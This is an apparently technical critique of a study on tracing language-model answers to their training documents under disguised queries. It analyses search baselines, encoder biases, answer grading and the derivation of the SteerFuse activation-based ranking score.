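For the bridge question, answer-only search looks for "Maren Tolk", and question-plus-answer search looks for "Who designed the Ostrel Bridge? Maren Tolk". Li and colleagues ran both forms with MinHash, which estimates word overlap, and with four ready-made encoders (MiniLM, MPNet, BGE-base and Contriever), for a total of ten searches. The encoders turn the query and every document into text embeddings and rank the documents by cosine similarity. The eleventh search uses embeddings from a language model, with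 a final component fine-tuned on material from the same domain.

The table averages the Recall@10 scores that Li and colleagues report for their nine target models.

| Search | Clean | RolePlay | Obfuscate | NoiseInjection | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash, answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MinHash, question + answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned embedding | 18.2 | 20.2 | 10.4 | 20.3 | 2.1 |
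| MiniLM, answer | 18.4 | 17.6 | 38.6 | 24.6 | 9.0 |
| MiniLM, question + answer | 54.0 | 37.2 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 10.6 |
| MPNet, answer | 17.0 | 16.0 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 7.9 |
| MPNet, question + answer | 51.6 | 37.4 | 4.9 | 21.4 | 10.1 |
| BGE-base, answer | 14.0 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 6.6 |
| BGE-base, question + answer | 39.0 | 34.3 | 10.3 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| Contriever, answer | 13.8 | 13.6 | 24.6 | 17.6 | 6.1 |
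| Contriever, question + answer | 18.0 | 13.6 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Best of the eleven for each model | 55.7 | 42.9 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 12.0 |

Li and colleagues compare their own methods with the bottom row. On plain questions, the best search puts a valid source in the top ten more than half the time. Adding a persona or filler, or scrambling the words, lowers that rate to around 40%, and asking the question indirectly lowers it to 12%.

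This row favors search because it reports the best search for each model and query condition, chosen after the scores were known. The best is a question-plus-answer search for all nine models on Clean and RolePlay, and an answer-only search for all nine on Obfuscate. An auditor who always used MiniLM with the question and answer would average 30.1% across the five conditions, compared with 37.3% for the bottom row. Since a scrambled question is easy to recognize, the auditor could switch to answer-only search in those cases, which would raise the average to 35.2%. Scores also vary widely between target models. On Clean, MiniLM with the question and answer finds 77.1% of the sources for TinyLlama and 28.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

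Contriever does much worse than the other encoders when given the question. Its original version learned from passages cut from the same document, without examples of questions matched to the passages that answer them. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* reports a Recall@10 of 0.41 for that version on a standard set of questions, against 0.71 for a version trained further on labelled examples. Li and colleagues don't say which version they used.

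The best baseline score also depends on which search methods are included. In the abstract on Microsoft's website, Li and colleagues report seven baselines, the best of which averages 35.0%.

### MinHash is a weak word search

MinHash uses a hash function to give every short word sequence in a text a fixed but random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. MinHash repeats this with many hash functions and estimates the similarity as the share of functions that give both texts the same smallest number.

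This works well for finding near-copies of similar length, and Li and colleagues used it that way to remove duplicates from FakeWiki. It works badly for matching a few words to a whole article. Li and colleagues don't give its settings as a search method, so suppose it uses sequences of three words and 128 hash functions. "Maren Tolk" is too short to contain a three-word sequence, so it scores zero against every document and the ranking is arbitrary. A five-word answer, the maximum length of FakeWiki's reference answers, contains three sequences, while a 500-word article contains up to 498. Even if the article repeats the whole answer, their similarity is only 3/498, or about 0.006. They would match on an average of 128 × 0.006 ≈ 0.8 hash functions, and 46% of the time they would match on none.

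Adding the question should help, though. "Who designed the Ostrel Bridge? Maren Tolk" contains five three-word sequences, and two of them ("designed the Ostrel" and "the Ostrel Bridge") are in the article. The similarity is 2/501, which gives a 40% chance of at least one agreement. Hardly any unrelated document would contain either phrase, so with these settings MinHash should find the source for a fair share of the clean questions, but it did no better than chance. Perhaps Li and colleagues used longer sequences. If they used five words, the question and answer would have no sequence in common with the article. Whatever the cause, MinHash scored at chance even when the query contained the bridge's full name, so it is a poor test of word search.

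A better test would have been BM25, the formula that beat both gradients and hidden states on real facts in the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues. Li and colleagues did not include it. In a common version of BM25, a word that occurs in n of N documents has the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose the corpus has 14,148 documents, as in the earlier estimate of chance. If four of them contain "Ostrel", its weight is 8.05. If 2,000 contain "designed", its weight is 1.96. A word that occurs in every document, such as "the", has a weight of almost zero. A rare name can therefore outweigh several ordinary words. The full formula also adjusts for how often the word occurs in the document and for the document's length.

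Under RolePlay and NoiseInjection, "Ostrel" is still in the query. Words like "curator" and "fog" would raise the scores of other articles, but few articles would contain enough of them to outrank the ones about the bridge. BM25 could therefore do well in three of the five query conditions. Under Obfuscate and Indirect, its success would depend on whether the name was still in the query or the model's answer contained a rare word. "Tolk" would be enough to find the article, but "larch" or "1794" might not be.

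On other tasks, BM25 has done better than some methods and worse than others. Zhu and colleagues found that it recovered 78.7% of the true source sentences, while a cruder word search, based on the longest sequence of words two sentences share in the same order, recovered 63.4%, so the choice of word search matters. On one task in a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, BM25 scored a perfect 1.00 while no attribution method exceeded 0.3. But *RARE* (2026) found that modern encoders did better than BM25 on four collections of documents. On general Wikipedia text, BM25's top ten results contained 64.6% of the information a question required, against 92.8% for a commercial encoder from OpenAI. The gap was narrower where the documents were more alike, with 59.9% against 67.7% for financial texts.

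FakeWiki differs from all of these because its generators made up names like the Ostrel Bridge. Avigad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that encoders can struggle with questions about particular entities, especially uncommon ones. Invented names should therefore favour BM25, but only a test would show by how much.

### What the encoders match

An encoder turns the whole query into one list of numbers, so anything a user adds to the question changes the list. Suppose an encoder averaged the parts of a text. Let the bridge question and the bridge article both have the list (1, 0), and let some filler about fog and an article about the weather both have (0, 1). A query that is one quarter question and three quarters filler then has the list (0.25, 0.75). Its cosine similarity is 0.32 with the bridge article and 0.95 with the weather article. Real encoders combine words in more complicated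 ways, but the example shows roughly why filler is harmful.

The FakeWiki scores fit this account. Under NoiseInjection, question-plus-answer search with MiniLM drops from 54.0% to 35.6%, while answer-only search, which leaves out the filler, rises from 18.4% to 24.6%. If the filler had mainly made the model's answers harder to trace, answer-only search should have got worse too. Under RolePlay, the score similarly falls to 37.2% with the question and barely changes without it. MPNet performs about as well as MiniLM with a persona but much worse with filler, falling from 51.6% to 21.4%. The wording around the question can therefore lower search scores substantially even when the question itself is intact.

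Documents have the same problem. The designer's name is one clause in an article about a bridge, and the article's list mostly reflects everything else. The experiments in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* used real facts and pairs of documents to isolate what raises a document's score. Each test had 250 questions and measured the difference in score between two versions of a document that both contained the answer. The encoders gave higher scores to:

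- documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did, rather than using a longer form of the same name
- a single sentence stating the fact, rather than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article
- documents that stated the fact at the beginning, rather than at the end
- documents that repeated the name of the subject.

The preference for exact names was large. The test statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) was 14.4 for a further-trained version of Contriever and 16.6 for another encoder, Dragon+. Values above about 1.97 are statistically significant. An encoder may therefore work partly as a word search, and a disguise that removes the name removes one of its best clues.

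The hardest test combined several of these preferences. One document repeated the subject's name but didn't contain the answer. The other stated the answer in a sentence with four unrelated sentences on either side. The original Contriever scored the document with the answer higher in only one of 250 cases (0.4%), and the best of the eight search models did so in 8%. When the first document also contained a false answer, the encoders scored that document higher every time.

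The two documents closely resemble a FakeWiki anti-document and a retro-generated document, so an encoder that fails on these pairs would very likely rank the anti-document about the bridge far above the pastry article. Recall@10 hides most such failures, so these biases probably explain little of the drop from Clean to the disguised conditions. They matter more to an auditor whose only valid source looks like the pastry article.

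The encoders' preference for familiar answers can even outweigh what the question asks. In a second test, Avigad and colleagues gave the same eight encoders a choice between two passages. One stated the relation in the question but gave an unexpected answer, while the other contained the expected answer but stated a different relation. For all eight, the second passage tended to score higher relative to the first when the encoder's own language model rated the expected answer as more likely. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 for Contriever to 0.30 for two others, over 1,000 examples each. For FakeWiki, this could affect a question such as what the bridge was made of, where "stone" is a more likely guess than "larch". However, the test queries contained only a question, and an auditor's query can also include the word "larch", which should weaken the effect.

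All four ready-made encoders tested on FakeWiki are small by current standards, and larger ones might do better. In *TeleEmbedBench* (2026), a test of search in telecommunications documents, noisy queries lowered the scores of MiniLM, MPNet and two BGE models by at least as large a proportion as those of larger encoders. The mean reciprocal rank of one large encoder, Qwen3, fell only from 0.733 to about 0.691.

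Larger encoders don't solve the whole problem, though. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested encoders built from large language models with five kinds of altered query in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. These encoders handled spelling mistakes better than older ones, but replacing words with synonyms remained a problem across model families, and paraphrasing did the most harm to short queries. FakeWiki's questions are short, and Obfuscate changes them more severely than synonym replacement or paraphrasing does.

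### Why scrambling can make an answer easier to trace

With Qwen2.5-7B as the target model and MiniLM as the encoder, question-plus-answer search falls from 70.9% on Clean to 18.3% under Obfuscate, but answer-only search unexpectedly rises from 7.3% to 59.2%. Answer-only search also rises for seven of the other eight target models.

The search probably uses the scrambled question, which would explain the fall. "Who watered the Ostrel Lantern?" would shift the query towards gardens and lamps, and the correct answer is too short to offset that shift.

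The rise is harder to explain. Li and colleagues attribute the good results of answer-only search under Obfuscate to leftover word overlap between the response and its source, but it is unclear why a scrambled question would lead to more overlap than a plain one.

The likely reason is that the model decodes the question and names its subject in the answer. Qwen2.5-7B may answer a plain question with "Maren Tolk", which gives the encoder two unfamiliar names to work with. If the question is in scrambled words, perhaps with the list of swaps, the model may reply "This seems to ask who designed the Ostrel Bridge. That was Maren Tolk." That answer contains nearly everything a clean question would have added. This explanation would fit the size of the effect, since 59.2% is not far below the 70.9% that MiniLM reaches with the clean question and answer together.

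This is an inference, and confirming it would require reading the responses. At least two other explanations are possible. If the model received the list of swaps, it might copy the list into its answer, so the original words would appear there without any decoding. Or unusual prompts might make models write more, including memorized passages from the article.

NoiseInjection partly tests the decoding explanation, because its questions are intact and need no decoding. If decoding were the only cause, answer-only search should do no better on NoiseInjection than on Clean. But its score rises from 24.0% to 57.5% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 12.9% to 35.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, so those two models probably write fuller answers to odd prompts in general. For Qwen2.5-7B the score hardly changes (7.3% to 9.3%), which fits the decoding explanation better.

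TinyLlama is the only model whose answers become harder to trace under Obfuscate, with answer-only search dropping from 57.5% on Clean to 18.7%. The high Clean score suggests that TinyLlama already answers plain questions in full sentences, so restating the questions would help little. It may also be too weak to understand the scrambled ones.

Counting how many answers contain the source article's title under Clean and how many do under Obfuscate would help settle the matter. Counting separately the answers that repeat the list of swaps would also test the copying explanation.

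Answer-only scores are hard to interpret as a measure of how well a disguise hides the source, because they may depend as much on how wordy the model is as on the disguise. A short, correct answer to a plain question can be harder to trace than a rambling answer to a scrambled one.

### Cleaning the question before the search

If the text around the question causes many of the search failures, an auditor could remove it before searching. None of the eleven baselines does this.

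The original question would be easiest to recover from RolePlay and NoiseInjection. A language model could extract it, and since FakeWiki builds both disguises from fixed templates, a few simple rules might be enough. The search would then use the original question and the model's answer to the disguised one. MiniLM's scores of 37.2% and 35.6% should return to around 54% if that answer is as good as the one on Clean, and recover less if the disguise also made the answer worse.

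An auditor who has Obfuscate's list of swaps can reverse each one and recover the exact question. Otherwise, a rewriting program would have to guess that "watered" means "designed", and answer-only search may be the better choice.

Rewriting helps indirect questions the least. The rewriter might turn the ferryman's complaint into "Who designed the bridge over the Sarn?", which is a better query than a riddle about a drawing board. But it can't restore the name "Ostrel" if nothing in the question points to it. If the riddle had also left out the river, there would be little to search for.

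In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested query rewriting on six search models, using 200 document pairs for each of the four preferences described above. Their questions weren't disguised, so the study shows whether rewriting makes encoders less sensitive to surface features, but not how well it removes a disguise. Rewriting appears at first to reduce this sensitivity, since having a language model reword the question lowered the average test statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

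Most of that improvement may not be real, because the test statistic also shrinks when the scores become noisier, even if the encoder is just as biased. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured directly how closely the scores tracked each feature. After rewriting, the scores depended slightly less on a document's length, but slightly more on exact word matches and much more on repetition and on the position of the answer. On the hardest pairs, where a document without the answer has every surface advantage, rewriting left Contriever's accuracy at 0.8% and raised that of another encoder, CoCoDR, only from 2.0% to 3.6%.

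A different repair, called HyDE, worked better on those pairs. A language model writes an imaginary passage that might answer the question, and the search uses that passage in place of the question. CoCoDR's accuracy rose to 20.0%, and to 26.0% when the language model had first trained on the relevant document. Contriever reached only 5.2% even with the trained language model. HyDE also made CoCoDR more biased on the simpler pairs, so an auditor would have to test it with the encoder they planned to use.

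Cleaning the query can also help when the distracting text is in the corpus. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) describes a search through saved conversations in which a stock phrase offering assistance ranked second and the correct document sixth. Adding a short instruction to the query moved the correct document to first place and the stock phrase out of the top results. This is a single example, and FakeWiki's corpus has no such phrases, but real collections often do.

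An auditor could adapt the version of HyDE with extra training to FakeWiki. The target model has already trained on the whole corpus, so the auditor could ask it to write the passage behind its answer and then search for that passage. For the ferryman's question, this might recover the name "Ostrel", which rewriting the question alone could not supply. It would work only if the model could still recall the fact when given the disguised question. Li and colleagues did not try this method.

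## When the disguise makes the model itself lose the fact

Suppose the ferryman's question leads the target model to answer "Isambard Brunel". No article in the corpus names him as the designer, so no ranking method can find a document that supports the answer. The correct result in FakeWiki is still the article on the Ostrel Bridge. If the method doesn't return it, the benchmark records a miss, just as it would if the model had answered "Tolk" and the method had failed to return the article.

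One recall score therefore mixes two failures. If a is the share of correct answers, then

recall = a × (recall on correct answers) + (1 − a) × (recall on wrong answers)

Very different situations can produce the same score. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | Correct answers | Recall on correct answers | Recall on wrong answers | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely recalls the fact | 30% | 60% | 0% | 18% |
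| The ranking method is weak | 90% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| The answer makes no difference to the ranking | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

In the top row, even a perfect method would reach only 30% if it still found nothing for the wrong answers. In the middle row, it would reach 90%. The bottom row is possible because a wrong answer can still lead to the article. For example, the wrong answer "Jorun Vell designed the Ostrel Bridge" names the bridge, and a search that includes the question may find the article whatever the model replies.

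Li and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct in each query condition, and they don't remove the wrong ones before calculating recall. Akyürek and colleagues tested only facts that their model got right after training. FakeWiki has a short reference answer for every question, so grading the responses would have taken little work. Without those grades, we can't tell whether the best method's 17.7% average under Indirect comes from a poor ranking method or a good one working with mostly wrong answers.

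### How the wording of a question governs recall

A model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when the request takes an unfamiliar form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested this with invented countries and capitals. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy trained on a set of facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question with its answer and "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies trained on the same text, which gave 1,000 new facts only as statements.

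The table gives the share of 300 new facts for which each copy produced the capital:

| Request | Copy trained on statements only | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Neither copy had seen the last two forms in training. Both did equally well on the statement, so the first copy had learned the facts but couldn't produce them after a colon. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts left its score in the bottom row at zero.

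Jang and colleagues then gave the first copy the list request ("- Capital of X:"), replaced the hidden state at the last token before the answer with the one from the statement request, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. States from requests about a different country (95.1%) or about currencies (94.6%) worked almost as well, while a random state restored nothing. The replacement therefore didn't have to contain the answer. It apparently let the model produce a capital it had already learned.

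Small changes near the end of a request had a large effect on accuracy. With the first copy, changing the colon in the list request to "is" raised accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Accuracy was lower with synonyms, at 35.9% for "The seat of government of X is" and 18.7% for "The main city of X is". Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request had almost no effect on either copy.

If FakeWiki's models behave the same way, RolePlay and NoiseInjection should reduce recall only slightly, because both usually put the plain question at the end. Obfuscate and Indirect should reduce it more, because they change the question itself. FakeWiki's models had learned to follow instructions before exposure, so they are more like the copy trained on five forms. They should have no trouble with a plain question, but a riddle or a satire is less like anything in that training.

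The size of the effect also depends on the model. After the same training on statements alone, accuracy on the list request was 4.8% for Llama-3.2-1B and 60.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jang and colleagues used one-sentence facts and models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and they warn that larger models and instruction tuning may change the result.

Ordinary rewording seems to do much less harm. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using both questions close to the source text and more natural versions of them. Across 104 statistical tests, they found no significant effect of phrasing. But both versions were clear questions, and the team discarded any fact whose questions allowed more than one answer. Rewording a question that still names the Ostrel Bridge is a much milder test than disguising it as the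 ferryman's complaint.

### Reversed and two-step questions

Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts less well in reverse. If an article mentions a band and then the club where it first played, asking for the club follows the order of the text and asking for the band reverses it. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the text and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models in multiple-choice tests, where the models had to recognize the answer rather than produce it.

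To test whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model supplied the correct answer in most of its attempts. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when asked directly. Facts from little-read pages were harder to recall even when the model had stored them.

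Smaller models often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. FakeWiki's models are at the small end of this range. The percentages don't apply directly to FakeWiki's models, because those models had just trained on the corpus, but some of their wrong answers may well come from facts they never learned.

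The ferryman's question may involve both a reversal and an extra step. Its best clue is the river, the Sarn, which the article mentions after the title "Ostrel Bridge". The model has to go from the river to the bridge, against the order of the text, and then from the bridge to its designer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two facts without writing out the steps. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the two facts separately and answered questions about each one almost perfectly. But when asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance unless they could write out the steps, which made them answer correctly far more often.

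FakeWiki's Indirect questions are probably easier in this respect. Models in the same study could combine new facts that appeared together in one training document, and the bridge article contains both the river and the designer. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training, and the fact that a bridge puts a ferryman out of work would come from that training. So an inability to combine two facts probably doesn't explain most of the low scores, unless a rewritten question relies on facts from separate FakeWiki articles.

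Written reasoning also helps with reversed questions, reducing GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. Whether FakeWiki's models wrote out any reasoning could therefore affect both their accuracy and how easily a search can trace their answers.

### Personas and filler

In RolePlay, the persona belongs to the person asking. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a description of that person affects six models' answers to factual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, an unrelated description reduced Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy from 87.6% to 60.0% but changed the other five models' scores by at most 1.3 points. On biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe answers, it lowered all six models' accuracy, by 3 to 22 points. These losses occurred even though the prompt included an instruction to answer objectively.

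Many of the failures were refusals. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated persona changed whether the answer was correct, and in 868 of them the model claimed not to know. One model, asked by an orthodontist about a river gorge, replied that its knowledge was in dentistry. A reply like that has no source in the corpus, even if the model can name the river when asked without the persona.

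Studies that give the model the persona resemble RolePlay less, and their results conflict. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of a standard knowledge test, and that shorter personas did less harm. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas usually help or make no difference, but that irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour often reduce performance. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 10.4 points on average but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B. A version of the 8B model is one of FakeWiki's targets, so RolePlay might even help it answer.

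The closest published equivalent of Indirect comes from Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusQAte*. They rewrote general-knowledge questions to remove the obvious names. "Who invented the telephone?" became a question about the person who let us "converse audibly across long distance". Other versions added related but irrelevant facts to the indirect wording. The percentages below are for answers given without examples or step-by-step reasoning:

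| Model | Plain question | Indirect | Indirect with extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.7 | 43.1 | 32.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9 | 36.7 | 35.2 |

Ghosh and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so "Pope, and his relative" counted as wrong when the reference was "Pope". If indirect questions produced wordier replies, some of the drop could come from the scoring. The extra facts were also related to the question, unlike the drifting thoughts and fog in NoiseInjection, so the last column is weak evidence about random filler. The unrelated preamble that Jang and colleagues used is more like the filler in NoiseInjection, and it did no harm.

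Disguising a question can also easily change what it asks. Seven annotators checked that each rewritten question kept its original answer, yet one published example asks whether one city is more populous than another and gives "Canberra" as the answer. That example comes from a third type of rewrite, which adds plausible wrong answers.

### Separating the failures under Indirect

The results from *ObfusQAte* make it likely that FakeWiki's models lose some facts under Indirect, but this loss probably doesn't explain the whole drop in recall. With indirect wording, GPT-4o kept 68% of its accuracy and Llama 3.3 70B kept 57%. If FakeWiki's models did the same, and search found the sources as easily as on Clean, the best search's recall would fall from 55.7% to between 32% and 38%, but it actually falls to 12.0%. Smaller models with less familiar facts may lose much more than GPT-4o does, but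 search also has to work from a question that no longer names the bridge.

With MiniLM, answer-only search has about half the average recall under Indirect that it has on Clean, and its recall falls for all nine models, so the answers must have changed. They may be wrong more often, or they may be correct but contain fewer useful names. RolePlay and NoiseInjection cause no such fall, so the models probably still remember most of the facts under those disguises.

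Grading the answers would resolve much of this uncertainty. Li and colleagues could report accuracy for each query condition, then report recall separately for correct and wrong answers. The grading should accept full sentences as well as exact matches. They could also measure how much the disguise hurts accuracy by counting the questions that a model answers correctly under Clean but incorrectly under Indirect.

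Some of those errors would come from questions that no longer have one clear answer. An auditor could check for such questions by giving the model the ferryman's question along with the Ostrel article and articles about several other bridges. If the model still doesn't answer "Tolk", the question is probably too vague, although a weak model might also misread a clear one.

When the model fails even on the plain question, the auditor could give it the beginning of the article and let it complete the sentence about the designer, or ask it a multiple-choice question. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0 to 44.0 after specialized training, while its multiple-choice scores on other tests held steady or improved slightly. The tests covered different facts, so they don't prove that the model could still recognize the answers it had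 stopped producing. FakeWiki could test whether a model can produce and recognize the same fact.

The ranking method needs a separate test. An auditor could replace every model answer with the reference answer, such as "Maren Tolk", and rerun the method with the indirect question. If recall rises sharply, the model's answers were limiting the method. If it stays near 18%, the method usually can't find the source even with the right answer. The comparison should use reference answers on Clean too, because the models' own answers may be longer and easier to trace. For text search, the test wouldn't require rerunning the target models. A method based on hidden states would need the target model to process the reference answers, but not to produce them itself.

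## Scoring documents by their direction in the model's activations

SteerFuse, one of the two methods that Li and colleagues propose, runs the target model on every candidate document and scores each document by the resulting hidden states. These are part of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. SteerFuse then combines this activation score with a text-embedding score, and it needs no training. The baseline searches compare only texts and don't use the target model's internals.

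### Pushing the model towards a document

SteerFuse builds on activation patching, in which researchers overwrite some of a model's activations during a run and measure how the output changes. Suppose the target model has answered "Tolk" to the ferryman's question. An auditor could record the model's hidden states as it reads the bridge article, then shift the hidden states that produce the answer slightly towards the recorded ones. If "Tolk" becomes more probable, the article fits the answer. Shifting the states towards an unrelated article, such as one on pastry, should raise the probability less.

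To write this down, let v_D be the average hidden state at a chosen layer while the model reads document D, scaled to length 1. Let h_i be the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer's i-th token, y_i. The patch mixes the two:

h̃_i = (1 − α) h_i + α v_D

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the push. The ideal score is the total rise in the log-probability of the answer:

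Δ(D) = Σ_i [ln p(y_i | h̃_i) − ln p(y_i | h_i)]

In general, each answer takes one normal run plus one patched run for each candidate document. With 3,500 test questions and the 14,148 candidates assumed earlier, that would be about 50 million patched runs for each query condition.

### From patched runs to a dot product

For a small push, a first-order expansion gives a good idea of the change without running the model again. Let g_i be the gradient of ln p(y_i) with respect to the hidden state h_i, and let g be the sum of these gradients over the answer's tokens. Then

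Δ(D) ≈ α g·v_D − α Σ_i g_i·h_i

g·v_D is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of g and v_D. The second term is the same for every document, so only g·v_D affects the ranking. The model needs to process each document only once, and the auditor can store the result.

These linear estimates can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching and overstated those effects by a factor of about two. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to non-linear behaviour in the part of the network after the patch. The main error term is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change to the activation and H describes how the output curves in response. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by that of the linear estimate to get a reliability score. A score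 near 0 means the estimate is trustworthy, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

Li and colleagues patch the final layer, where little of the network remains to cause such errors. The only step left is the output matrix, which has a row W_w for every token w in the vocabulary. The dot product h·W_w is the token's *logit*, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. At this layer the gradient has an exact formula:

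g_i = W_{y_i} − Σ_w p_i(w) W_w

This is the row of the answer token minus the expected row, which is the average of all rows weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. SteerFuse drops the expected row to save computation. What remains is

activation score of D = cosine similarity of Σ_i W_{y_i} and v_D

In the experiments, Li and colleagues also split long documents into chunks of whole sentences and gave each document its highest chunk score.

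The reasons for these shortcuts are weaker at the final layer than elsewhere. No later layers need rerunning, so even the exact score would require only new logits and probabilities. Computing the expected row takes about one extra multiplication by the output matrix per answer token, which the model already does once for each token it picks. Li and colleagues do not report comparing the shortcut with either alternative.

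### Two documents in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Tolk", with the row (1, 0), and "Vell", with the row (−1, 0). Before answering "Tolk", the model's state is (0, 1). Both logits are 0, so each name has a probability of 0.5. The expected row is then (0, 0), and the gradient is the row for "Tolk". If the bridge article has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and an article about the weather has (0.28, 0.96), their dot products with the gradient are 0.80 and 0.28. The bridge article ranks first, whether or not the expected row is subtracted.

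Now add (0, 2) to both rows, making them (1, 2) and (−1, 2). In any given state, both logits change by the same amount, so the model's probabilities are exactly what they were. The expected row becomes (0, 2), and the gradient is still (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0). But SteerFuse uses the row (1, 2) on its own:

| Score for the answer "Tolk" | Bridge article | Weather article |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gain in log-probability, α = 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.130 |
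| First-order estimate of that gain | 0.400 | 0.140 |
| Dot product with the full gradient | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Dot product with the answer's row | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Cosine similarity with the answer's row | 0.894 | 0.984 |

The weather article now ranks first only because the row was dropped. The linear approximation did not affect the order. For the bridge article, Zhang and Wang's error term is −0.08, which corrects 0.40 to 0.32, and the reliability score is 0.2.

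The same thing can happen with a full vocabulary. Adding one vector to every row never changes what a model predicts, but it can change SteerFuse's ranking. Subtracting the vocabulary's average row from each answer row would be an easy fix, and the auditor would have to compute that average only once.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the dropped term can matter when the model is spreading its probability widely or when competing tokens are likely. It also matters when the model is almost certain, as we can see by rewriting the gradient as

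g_i = (1 − p_i)(W_{y_i} − R_i)

where p_i is the probability of the answer token and R_i is the weighted average row of all the other tokens. If the model gives "Maren" a probability of 0.6 and then "Tolk" 0.99, the full gradient multiplies their terms by 0.4 and 0.01. SteerFuse applies no such factor.

This may help because it avoids the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected of weakening gradient methods. The drawback is that (1 − p_i) would also have reduced the weight of predictable words. SteerFuse gives "the" and "by" as much weight as the name in an answer such as "The bridge was designed by Maren Tolk", apart from differences in the lengths of their rows.

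### What the activation score measures

Since v_D is an average over the document's tokens, its dot product with the row for "Tolk" is, up to scaling, the average logit of "Tolk" across the document. The activation score therefore depends on how strongly the model predicted that the answer's tokens would come next as it processed the document.

In the bridge article, that expectation may be strong only after the word "Maren". Suppose the logit of "Tolk" is 15 points higher there than elsewhere. This adds 0.025 to the average over 600 tokens, but 0.3 to the average over a chunk of 50 tokens. Splitting documents into chunks is therefore likely to help a good deal when the fact occupies one clause.

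The rest of the average is mostly background. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) multiplied the final-layer representations of whole texts by the output matrix to see which tokens scored highest. For ordinary language models, the top tokens included some words from the text but were mostly uninformative ones such as "and" and "the". They traced this to the strongest direction in the models' text representations. Adjusting the representations along that direction brought out more meaningful words, so the representations already contained that information, but the strongest direction had obscured it.

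Nie and colleagues also built a search method from nearly the same sum as SteerFuse. Their method adds up the products between a document's representation and the output rows of the query's tokens and some related tokens. It kept about 80% of the performance of the full representations. They used language models that had been trained further as encoders, whereas SteerFuse uses the target model as it is.

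The activation score therefore seems to work like a loose word search. It should favour any document that makes the model likely to predict "Tolk", including one about other engineers with the same surname.

Research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its hidden states, gives another reason to be cautious about reading meaning into such directions. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) derived directions from multiple-choice questions in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then applied the same directions to questions in which A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The preference for the old letters rose by 3.00 in log-probability, while the preference for the intended meanings fell by 0.33. The effect emerged mainly in later layers, and a component with 15.4% of the direction's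 squared length produced 96.3% of the effect.

The directions followed the meaning on one of the three datasets, so this doesn't always happen. They also came from contrasts between matched examples rather than averages over documents. But a direction in a late layer can promote particular tokens without promoting the idea they stood for, and SteerFuse works in the last layer and uses only token rows on the answer side.

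### Adding the text score

Because the activation score is noisy, SteerFuse combines it with the cosine similarity that MiniLM gives for the question plus the answer. The two scores have different ranges, so the main version converts each to a z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The final score is

λ × (text z-score) + (1 − λ) × (activation z-score)

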